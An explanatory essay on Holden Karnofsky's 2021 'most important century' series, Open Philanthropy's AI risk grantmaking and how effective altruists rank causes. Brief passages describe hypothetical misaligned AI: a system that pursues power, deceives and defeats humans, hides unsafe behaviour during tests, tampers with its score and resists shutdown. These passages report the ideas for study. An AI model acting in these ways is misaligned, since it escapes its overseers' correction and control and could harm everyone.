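# The "Most Important Century" Essays and Effective Altruist Priorities

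## The essays, their author and the movement in 2021

The "most important century" series is a set of essays about artificial intelligence and the long-run future of humanity. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published them on the blog Cold Takes between July and September 2021. He argues that this could be the most important century for humanity because AI may bring about a radically different future before the century ends. Many of the first readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that was already putting money and careers into AI risk. It is therefore hard to tell how much the essays changed the movement's priorities rather than recording existing ones.

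### Effective altruism and how its members compare causes

In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, described effective altruism as both an intellectual project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible and a practical project of acting on the answers. EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* reproduces the wording. In practice, members give away part of their income, pick careers or start organizations according to where they think the effort will do the most good.

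Most charities start with a problem and look for ways to solve it. Effective altruists also ask which problem to work on, a question they call cause prioritization, and they usually compare candidates by scale, neglectedness and tractability. The three criteria fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale (many writers say "importance") is the good that comes from solving one more percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources. A grant of $1 million doubles the budget of a field that spends $1 million a year but adds only 0.1 percent to the budget of one that spends $1 billion, so extra money can do more good on a small, neglected problem than on a much bigger, well-funded one.

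People rarely have the numbers for this formula, so in practice they rely heavily on judgment. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes from experience that importance tends to determine which broad cause people favor, such as global health, factory farming or AI safety, while tractability drives the arguments about strategy within a cause. If that is right, an argument that raises the stakes of AI has an unusually large influence on how people rank causes, and Karnofsky's argument is mostly about stakes. It relies on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a main moral priority.

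### Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky worked on global poverty before he turned to AI. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague at an investment firm, founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out bed nets to prevent malaria. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's work with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who wanted to give away most of a very large fortune and were open to funding riskier projects. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder associated with effective altruism when the essays came out.

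Karnofsky published the essays on Cold Takes, a personal blog whose *About (+highlights)* page carries the line "All opinions are my own." Readers still had good reason to see them as more than personal opinion, especially if they hoped for a grant or a job at an organization that depended on such grants. Karnofsky was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and drew most of the evidence from its technical reports, which its staff had written to guide grants aimed at the long-term future. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization within the movement, interviewed Karnofsky about the series in 2021 and introduced it as part of the worldview behind the grantmaking of Open Philanthropy's longtermist team.

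Karnofsky also had close ties to the companies building AI. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He gave up the co-CEO post in 2023 to work on AI safety, spent time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*. He led development of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company released that version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

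### A galaxy-wide future

The series consists of eleven essays and a guest post, and it opens with space settlement rather than AI. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky, 2021) begins with the prospect that humans or their digital descendants will one day settle the galaxy, which no other species seems to have done. Karnofsky points out that even if this takes 500 years, or 100,000, the difference from a date in this century is less than one pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy's history. People alive today would still be among the very first of all the people who will ever exist.

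Karnofsky grants skeptics that humanity may never settle other planets, because doing so may prove impossible, nobody may want to, or humanity may destroy itself first. He puts the combined probability of such outcomes above 50% and claims only that nobody should be close to certain of them.

Settling the galaxy would matter more if the resulting civilization were stable, and Karnofsky suggests that "digital people", conscious beings who exist as software, could make such stability possible. They could experience anything their virtual surroundings offered. Whoever controlled those surroundings could copy these people, run them at different speeds or reset them, and so might fix a society's rulers and values for billions of years. Karnofsky thinks the result could be a utopia or a dystopia, and he declines to say that expansion would be good. He emphasizes that somebody's choices would decide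 the outcome, possibly permanently.

### How AI could bring it quickly

Nothing in the argument so far singles out this century. The next step is that economic growth of a few percent a year, which has lasted as long as anyone alive can remember, cannot continue indefinitely. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years, which is more than one of today's world economies for each atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down at some point, though it could speed up first. In the outline of the series, Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series: roadmap*, Karnofsky tells readers to expect stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than more of the same.

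The case for a possible explosion in economic growth rests on a feedback loop, which Karnofsky explains on the Cold Takes summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*. For most of history, more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth leveled off and extra resources started to make people richer instead of more numerous. Machines that could have the ideas would restore the loop, since extra resources would buy more machines. In standard growth models, fully automated innovation sends productivity to infinity this century. Real economies run into physical limits, but growth could still be explosive before they reach them.

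*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as a collection. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", because something narrower would be enough. PASTA is his main example of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

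Karnofsky's explanation of how PASTA might be built starts with AlphaZero, a program that became very good at chess by playing against itself and adjusting its internal connections after each game. He considers it wildly impractical to train an AI in the same way on a game of "advance science", with a panel of human judges scoring its moves. He expects developers to train separate systems to write papers, design experiments and check other systems' work for errors, with "manager" systems to assign the tasks, until together they can do everything that once needed a researcher. Computers already helped with research in 2021, but people remained the bottleneck. PASTA would remove that bottleneck, and if it were as good as humans at making more PASTA, it would keep producing more without them.

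Building PASTA by trial and error is dangerous because the resulting system may get results while its designers know very little about its goals. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system is rewarded in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because that often goes along with advancing technology. It starts to pursue electric power for its own sake, and nobody notices until it is already powerful. Researchers call an AI with such unintended goals misaligned. Karnofsky thinks misaligned PASTA systems might deceive and defeat humans, in which case their goals could shape the civilization that spreads through the galaxy.

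### The forecasts of 2021

For the last step, the date of transformative AI, Karnofsky relied most on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, whose 2020 report introduced the "biological anchors" method. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra estimated the cost of training an AI model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks that humans do. In 2021 that cost was roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. She then projected how computing would get cheaper and AI budgets would grow, and dated transformative AI to when the budgets would cover the cost.

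Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set out his own conclusion alongside this and other estimates of the probability of transformative AI:

| Estimate, as given in 2021 | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
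| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The researchers answered a question about "human-level machine intelligence", and a minority who got a differently worded question gave much later dates. The "semi-informative priors" estimate is based only on how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how much they have put into it, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It is a useful check because it uses almost no information about how AI works, and it still gives a one in five chance of transformative AI by 2100.

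Open Philanthropy produced both the biological anchors report and the semi-informative priors report, as Karnofsky disclosed. In a follow-up that November, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method but defended it as a way to put rough limits on AI timelines.

The series closes with a "Call to Vigilance" rather than a call to action. Karnofsky thought that many possible actions on AI might make matters worse, and that it was often hard to tell which ones would. He asked readers to do whatever looked good on almost any view and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later.

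### AI risk before the essays

Effective altruists were funding work on AI risk years before the essays appeared. According to the profile *Holden Karnofsky* at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. Such profiles tend to be self-descriptions, but the grants support the claim. The episode notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* mention a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which they date to 2016, five years before the first essay. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that the foundation's longtermist team was already making very large decisions about money and talent based on the thesis.

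The ideas were older than the essays. In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky claims little or no originality. He credits years of conversation among effective altruists and the related rationalist community, names Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano as direct sources for much of the thinking, and describes the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as a wide general influence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky recommends as further reading, came out in 2014. Carlsmith, who joined and later led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated the organization's own key beliefs, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He says the essays summarize and expand on the team's research.

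All this is good evidence about the priorities of the movement's largest funder and best-known thinkers. It is weaker evidence about the priorities of ordinary members, which could have changed more slowly than the funding and are better measured by surveys. The essays cannot have put AI on the movement's agenda, because it was already there. If they had a large effect, it came from persuading more people or from giving those already persuaded a single argument to cite.

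### From 2021 to 2023

Any such effect is difficult to isolate, because a good deal else happened to effective altruism, and to AI, over the next two years.

- July to September 2021: Karnofsky publishes the essays. The archive of Cold Takes has the first on 13 July and a closing summary on 23 September.
- February 2022: Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launches the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of longtermist grants, including grants for AI safety.
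- August 2022: William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, publishes *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism written for the general public.
- November 2022: FTX goes bankrupt, the Future Fund's staff resign and the movement comes under heavy public scrutiny. On 30 November OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Karnofsky begins a second run of posts on AI risk in the same week, which continues into February 2023.
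- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the first version of ChatGPT.

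## How the argument could change a ranking of causes

A reader could accept every forecast in the essays and still rank malaria as the top cause. The thesis is about how much may happen this century, whereas a ranking of causes depends on what people can do about each problem. For example, if a nearby star were certain to explode in 2080 and sterilize the Earth, this century would be very important, but no donation would help.

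### From a pivotal century to a priority

The thesis justifies devoting more money and careers to AI only if three further premises hold: people can influence how the arrival of advanced AI goes, somebody knows which actions would improve it, and extra effort would still change the odds beyond what others are already doing. Karnofsky admits in the second-to-last essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes), that finding helpful actions is a big "if".

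The premise that people can influence how the transition goes is the easiest to grant. Karnofsky ranks four ways it might go, and the worst is a world run by misaligned AI. He considers "adversarial technological maturity" slightly better. In that outcome, rival countries or coalitions rush to copy their AIs or digital people and spread through space before anyone else does, possibly going to war over it. He would prefer negotiated limits on such expansion. He thinks the best outcome would be a delay before any irreversible step, long enough for people to work out what future they want. Humans will decide how fast to build AI and on what terms, so their choices will probably affect which of these outcomes they get.

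Knowing what helps is much harder. For example, a grant might let a well-intentioned company build powerful AI sooner. Someone who thinks mainly about competition would welcome it, because whoever gets there first may make the crucial decisions. Someone who thinks mainly about caution would consider it harmful, because haste leaves less time for alignment research and for building trust between countries. The answer depends partly on how difficult it is to align AI, and the people who had thought most about that disagreed widely. In an informal survey Karnofsky cites of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. He gave serious weight to both ways of thinking but feared that people would overrate competition, partly because speeding up a favored country or company is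 exciting and can make money.

Karnofsky also did not think that extra money would reliably improve the odds of a good outcome. He wrote that there was "no easy translation" between the two, and that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone relax about alignment. In his view, the world was short of people who took the problem seriously and understood it. Anyone who ranked AI first because of the essays therefore had more reason to change jobs than to redirect donations.

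### An illustration with invented numbers

These premises fit into a simple score for AI work:

score = probability of the thesis × value at stake × change in the odds per million dollars

The probability and the value at stake together make up what effective altruists usually call scale. The change in the odds is how much $1 million raises the chance of a good outcome if the thesis is true, and it covers both tractability and neglectedness.

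Suppose that a bad outcome would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that spending $1 million on AI work raises the chance of a good outcome by one in a million. If the thesis has a 1% chance of being true, AI work saves 0.01 × 8 billion × 0.000001 = 80 lives per $1 million, on average. Malaria nets save about 220, at the GiveWell estimate of $4,500 per life that Lifland (2022) uses in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. Now suppose a reader finishes the essays and raises the probability to 20%. The average for AI work rises to 1,600 lives, which ranks it above nets.

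| Effect of $1 million on the odds, if the thesis is true | Lives saved if the thesis is 1% likely | Lives saved if the thesis is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million better | 80 | 1,600 |
| One in a billion better | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| One in a million worse | −80 | −1,600 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | 220 | 220 |

Most of the essays are about the probability and the stakes, and the table shows how much they leave open. Two people who agree that the thesis is 20% likely could easily differ by a factor of a thousand about what $1 million achieves, because there are no past AI transitions to check against. That disagreement is much larger than the twentyfold gain from the essays. If the money does harm, becoming more convinced of the thesis also raises the expected damage twentyfold, so a convinced reader has more reason both to act and to be careful.

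Counting future people raises the value at stake. If a good outcome would mean a thousand times as many lives, the 1.6 in the table becomes 1,600 and AI ranks first again. Multiplying by a large number of future people can make up for weak evidence that the money helps, but it cannot turn a harmful action into a helpful one. It can also make up for a very low probability, so with enough future people, someone who thinks the thesis has a 0.1% chance of being true should still put AI first.

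Karnofsky was not comfortable with the idea that larger stakes could simply offset a low probability. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he raised the idea that much of Open Philanthropy's longtermist strategy might still follow if the thesis had only a 0.1% chance of being true, but added, "I'm not really sure it does." He said the foundation's decisions rested on there being a really good chance that the thesis is true. Any argument that the probability is low therefore damages his case more than multiplying probability by stakes would suggest.

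### Does the case need longtermism?

The thesis puts the turning point within the lifetimes of many people now living, so AI work could make sense even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. Karnofsky still based his argument on future people. In the same interview, he described going from bed nets to farm animals to the digital people of later centuries, who might be most of the people anyone could ever help. But if transformative AI has about an even chance of arriving by 2060, as he forecast, an AI catastrophe could also kill people alive today.

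Several effective altruists made this argument openly in 2022. One was Neel Nanda, who was working full-time on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, but did not really identify as a longtermist. *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (Nanda, 2022) names the essays as a partial inspiration. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Nanda argued that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime, or a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic doing so, was enough to justify most of what the movement wanted people to do. He put the AI risk at probably 10 to 20%. He considered talk of astronomical numbers of future people an unnecessary distraction in introductory material, because each extra philosophical claim could lose the listener.

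Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made much the same case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He pointed to Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they knew. He also calculated that a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost roughly $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than a one in a million chance, so in practice a thoughtful person with short-term concerns would support the same work as a longtermist.

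Nanda's acknowledgment is direct evidence that the essays influenced this argument, but they were not its only source. Alexander relied on Cotra's report, and commenters on both posts pointed out that Carl Shulman had already made the argument on a podcast.

Some replies raised premises that the thesis leaves out. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that a problem's importance is not enough without a good plan for improving it, and that many people in AI and biosecurity believed incautious work would make matters substantially worse. The same commenter said the pitch would do little to persuade someone already working on factory farming, who could answer that factory farming is important and neglected too. Nanda had conceded that someone could reasonably accept his argument and still consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. Another commenter thought this concession undermined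 his case, since longtermism is hardly a distraction if it moves AI from "very important" to "most important".

William MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was about to come out, worried about what people would do if they accepted only half the argument. In a reply to Alexander, he imagined people with no interest in future generations learning how transformative AI could be. They might notice that aligned AI could give them an extremely long and happy life, judge the risk small by comparison, and try to speed AI up. They might also lose interest if AI progress slowed down. MacAskill preferred to promote his actual goal, because people who share a goal can change their methods when the facts change.

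In another reply to Alexander, a commenter argued that even if the risk from AI over the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, the weight of the long-term future would still make it an extremely important problem for a longtermist, and perhaps the most important one. That is much less clear for somebody who discounts the future at 5% a year. An argument based only on people now alive needs a fairly high probability of disaster, and the commenter considered the published arguments for a high probability brittle.

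Eli Lifland gave the most useful response, doing the calculations that Nanda had skipped. Lifland counted only people alive today and started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could cut AI risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of such spending, or $3 billion, and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Cutting a 10% risk by 1% lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which across 8 billion people saves 8 million lives on average, at $375 each. His other estimates were $450 for animal welfare (per equivalent of a human life), $1,000 for preventing engineered pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for malaria nets.

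On these figures, AI is therefore twelve times cheaper than nets, but Lifland still described the options as approximately equal because he did not trust such figures to within a factor of 10 or even 100. For engineered pandemics, for example, he relied on a paper that implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, then divided that by roughly a hundred to get his best guess because the paper described its estimate as conservative. He concluded that strongly preferring existential risk over other causes may require caring about future people, and otherwise depends on debatable claims about how easily money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

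Commenters on Lifland's post mostly took its argument further. One had calculated for an 80,000 Hours newsletter that lowering existential risk by a percentage point would beat GiveWell's charities at any price below $234 billion. The first point might cost only $10 billion, but the next could cost $100 billion or more, so the advantage would shrink quickly as funding grew. This commenter thought moderate weight on longtermism was enough to put existential risk on top. Another pointed out that many people alive today will have died by 2090, so a catastrophe then would kill far fewer of them than Lifland's method assumes. An argument from present lives is therefore strong if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s but much weaker if it arrives near the end of the century, although either date would satisfy the thesis.

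Alexander replied that ordinary people do not choose causes by cost per life, and would rather prevent their own deaths than improve conditions for chickens. He also said that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That feeling places some value on the future. So the near date made AI a serious candidate for the top cause for people who reject longtermism, but nobody in this exchange showed that AI clearly ranked first.

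### What Karnofsky asked of readers in 2021

Karnofsky asked for little, which is consistent with how little he claimed to know about which actions help. His second-to-last essay lists four actions that seemed good on almost any view: doing technical research on alignment, researching strategic questions such as how hard alignment is, making governments and societies more humane and thoughtful, and spreading these ideas while building communities of people who share them.

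Karnofsky asked even less of readers in the last essay, *Call to Vigilance*, where he described his mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He suggested that they learn about AI, science and policy, move their careers in a relevant direction when a chance came up, and meet others with the same interests, for which he considered effective altruism the best venue. The only thing he asked them to do immediately was fill in a form with their skills and interests, so that he or his colleagues could find them when a suitable job opened up.

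The essays direct interested people toward effective altruism and toward a contact list that the head of a large foundation could use in hiring, without telling donors to take money away from malaria nets. If the essays changed priorities this way, the change would appear in people's careers some years later.

### The sequel series

Karnofsky later called these suggestions "pretty lame". In 2022 and early 2023 he wrote a sequel series, collected as *Implications of Most Important Century*, to answer the question "So what? What can I do to help?" Most of its twelve posts explain the dangers of AI, such as how AI systems could overpower humanity even without being much smarter than people, or why a system that appears safe in tests might be hiding something. Four, published between 25 January and 24 February 2023, discuss what to do.

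The Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* contains a warning that applies to the original essays. Karnofsky imagines trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend accepts only the claim about power, which is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right people build AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several significant cases. He therefore had mixed feelings about spreading the message that powerful AI is important and may be close, unless people also explained the risks. The thesis on its own comes close to that message, though the 2021 essays did discuss misalignment at some length. He preferred people to explain why misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including its builders, why AI systems might behave deceptively, and why companies should have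 to demonstrate safety before releasing powerful systems. He also wanted alignment research to have more prestige.

Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists roles for readers who wanted to change jobs, along with the skills each requires. The roles include safety research and engineering, information security to stop people from stealing powerful AI systems, general roles at AI companies, government and think tank work, electoral politics, and forecasting. This is much more specific than the advice of 2021, but Karnofsky warned that whatever job readers took, their work would "almost certainly be useless (or harmful) according to someone". He thought it better to build skills outside AI than to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit, and he discouraged anyone from trying to be a hero.

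Karnofsky's advice to companies followed from the view that the world would be better off taking longer to build transformative AI. The Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help* recommends alignment research, work on safety standards, and much stronger security than commercial interests alone would justify. Karnofsky also wanted fewer flashy demonstrations, and legal structures that would let a company put humanity ahead of its shareholders. He urged companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and to choose investors and employees who would accept that decision.

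Karnofsky gave governments his most hesitant advice. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, he said he was "nervous about most possible ways" they could get involved in AI at that point. He thought governments found it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer made sense, and he wanted them to keep their options open.

By January 2024, Karnofsky was more confident that readers could find something useful to do. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he recalled that about two years earlier he had written that concrete opportunities were hard to point to, and said this was changing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see. One was to deliberately train AI models to be deceptive, so that researchers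 can study deception and learn to detect it. He said that people on such projects can usually tell whether they have solved their problem, which was rarely true when AI safety consisted largely of theory and persuasion.

That makes it easier to believe that somebody knows which actions help, but people still disagree about whether some of the work does more harm than good. Karnofsky, who by then had a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife's stake, argued that a leading AI company can develop cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy, and that most of Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it slowed down. Critics replied that the company encourages the race by staying at the frontier, which could cancel much or all of the benefit of its safety research.

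## How Open Philanthropy explained its bets on AI

Open Philanthropy made AI one of its main priorities in 2016, five years before Karnofsky published the essays. Its leaders acted on a belief they had formed in private conversations, and its researchers wrote up the technical case several years later. The essays put that case in plain language, and in 2023 the foundation offered prizes for the best arguments against it.

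### Conversations, 2011 to 2015

GiveWell staff spoke with the Singularity Institute in February 2011, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in it. The institute, a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief 2015 investigation to help decide whether the topic deserved more study, lists the contacts that followed. Karnofsky met MIRI in 2013 and 2014. The foundation published notes of conversations with three senior computer scientists and talked informally with two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt (then a PhD student) and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic).

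Open Philanthropy's staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI, but wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to them. In 2015 many prominent researchers signed an open letter about the future of AI, and the staff were unsure how many of them really thought people might lose control of it. If the signatories did think so, the staff wrote, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they did not, that was also a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the question were apparently not examining it. By this reasoning, the letter could not have reassured anyone, whatever its signatories believed. Experts' failure to examine a problem suggests that it is neglected, but is poor evidence that the problem is real.

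The foundation published no argument for some of its judgments, so outsiders who disagreed had nothing to check. For example, the staff thought nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced AI agent that would avoid these dangers. The foundation explained in a footnote that their reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" because it came from reading and many informal conversations.

The 2015 investigation also includes an idea similar to PASTA, the automated science that Karnofsky put at the center of his thesis six years later. As one reason for doubt, the staff mentioned that a narrower AI might analyze scientific papers and propose experiments without being good at strategy or persuasion. They thought such systems might change the world before fully general AI existed, and that this could make the risks very different from the usual picture.

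### The bet of 2016

Open Philanthropy committed itself to work on AI in May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" and defined it much as the essays do. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the case for acting and announced that AI would be a major priority that year and a larger bet than any other focus area. The foundation was betting mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and Karnofsky was not sure it would find any very large grants to make.

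Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. If he had thought the chance negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but a less prominent one. He reasoned that philanthropy works slowly, by supporting people and institutions for years before they achieve much, so a technology that might be 20 years away was already urgent. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a precedent for this kind of philanthropy. In the early 1990s the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for researchers to brief two senators on their report about Soviet nuclear weapons, and later that year the senators introduced a law that paid for dismantling many of those weapons.

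His biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful safety research so far ahead, because he thought future AI would be too different from the AI of 2016 for the work to apply. He changed his mind partly because the technology might arrive sooner, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could start on. For example, a program that learns to play video games by maximizing its score can act only within the game, but a more capable system with access to the outside world might tamper with whatever records its score and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

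Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers when choosing causes and making grants. One person's change of mind could therefore lead the foundation to back an unusual cause early, but it could also lead to grants before anyone had written a case that would convince a skeptic. A year later Dewey (2017), the program officer in charge, said in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time.

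Karnofsky's views in 2016 were milder than those in the essays. He then expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. By 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds, and he devoted much more attention to misaligned AI. He had also worried in 2016 that publicity could do harm, since alarming media coverage might lead to premature regulation. Publishing a series of essays for the general public departed from that caution.

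### Writing the belief down

In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy wrote down its reasoning. The belief behind its largest decisions had existed only in informal conversations, on whiteboards and in shared Google documents, and he said it felt "very unhealthy" to bet on that basis. Skeptics had no text to criticize, and there was too much to cover in a conversation. So about two years before the interview, the foundation started its worldview investigations. Researchers wrote up the most important parts of the belief, in as much technical detail as necessary, to let skeptics respond.

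The essays draw on several of the resulting reports. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, which Cotra needed for her biological anchors forecast. Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" gave Karnofsky a more cautious forecast to set beside Cotra's. Karnofsky's claim that economic growth could explode relies on David Roodman's model of world output over thousands of years and on another report by Davidson, about whether advanced AI could cause such growth. Carlsmith also wrote a long report on the danger that AI systems might seek power over people. It breaks the risk into a chain of premises and gives a probability for each.

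These reports mostly cover the parts of the thesis about growth and AI. The case for a galaxy-wide civilization, which accounts for most of the stakes, depends much more on Karnofsky's essays and on older writing by other people.

The best-known near-term estimate also changed little after the research. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. In the essays, five years later, he put the probability by 2036 at over 10%, and Cotra's method produced a similar figure. His first guess may have been good. It may also be that people who work for an organization tend to reach answers close to the ones it is already acting on, although Davidson's 8% shows that they did not all reach the same answer. The reports made it possible to check the belief, but they were not an independent check, because Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote them.

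Anyone could read the reports, but they were dense, and no single text explained how they fitted together, which Karnofsky said was starting to drive him crazy. He wrote the essays to fill that gap. He described his motive as partly "unstrategic", a feeling that somebody ought to do something about such a weird situation. He also believed that the foundation was held back by how few people saw the world as it did. The essays are harder to classify than the reports because he wrote them both to explain a funder's reasoning to the public and to win people over to it.

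### The grants before and after 2021

Most of the growth in Open Philanthropy's AI grants came before the essays. If the essays had changed the foundation's own thinking, its grants might show a jump around 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants in the foundation's database, fits a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021. After adjusting for inflation, the total rose by about $9 million a year. Working backward from the analysis's forecasts puts the line at roughly $3 million in 2015 and $59 million in 2021.

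The line is a poor guide to any particular year, since the totals typically missed it by around $26 million, judging from the reported error. Even with no underlying trend, a slope this steep would turn up about one time in nine. The totals are uneven partly because the database records the whole of a multiyear grant in one year. In 2021, for example, the foundation awarded about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Even a real shift of $20 million in 2021 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

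The following years are a fairer test, since the last essay came out in September 2021 and grants take time to arrange, but they also show no clear effect. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), the foundation's annual review, reports that grants to reduce global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. That total includes pandemic preparedness and movement building as well as AI, and the growth is measured from before Karnofsky wrote the essays. In 2023 the foundation gave about $46 million to AI safety, well below the nearly $80 million expected from the earlier trend. Some grants may be classified differently in the two counts, but the gap is large enough that a lasting rise above the trend from 2021 is unlikely.

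A lack of money and staff, and uncertainty about strategy, probably limited the grants in those years more than any doubt that AI was important. The value of the foundation's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and it paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. It also had too few grantmakers. In Cotra, Hazell, Schukraft and colleagues (2023), *AMA*, a question-and-answer session about a hiring round, staff said that the technical specialists who had led the alignment grants had left a while before, and that Cotra had moved from research to grantmaking only in late 2022. The head of AI governance grantmaking had put off hiring for several years because the team's strategy kept changing, and later considered this a mistake.

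At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy reconsidered how to divide its money between catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. Berger, by then its sole chief executive, reported that it aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants. One major reason, which required no change in its views on AI, was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. The foundation had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, expected funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. The foundation assumes by default that halving a field's funding doubles what an extra dollar achieves, so each extra dollar became more than twice as valuable.

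Berger, however, wrote that rapid advances over the previous two years had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI and to put more importance on avoiding bad ones. Some colleagues had been less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. Berger had been co-CEO alongside Karnofsky since 2021 and had presumably heard the argument many times, but he did not mention the essays in explaining his change of mind.

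Over the same period the foundation cut its planned donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, their 2020 level. Berger explained that GiveWell had become very good at attracting other donors, and that the foundation had found global health programs of its own that looked more cost-effective, on which it planned to maintain or increase spending. The cut therefore doesn't by itself show that money moved from malaria nets to AI, although the loss of assets did hit global health harder.

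Large new donors have been slow to appear elsewhere too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 survey of the field, reports that Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its AI safety donations over 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is about to begin giving on a large scale, but the other big funders have all been involved for a long time, and AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from recently persuaded donors. If the essays persuaded many readers, few of them were rich enough to become large donors. Grant totals don't measure career changes, for which the foundation's own surveys of people in the field are better evidence.

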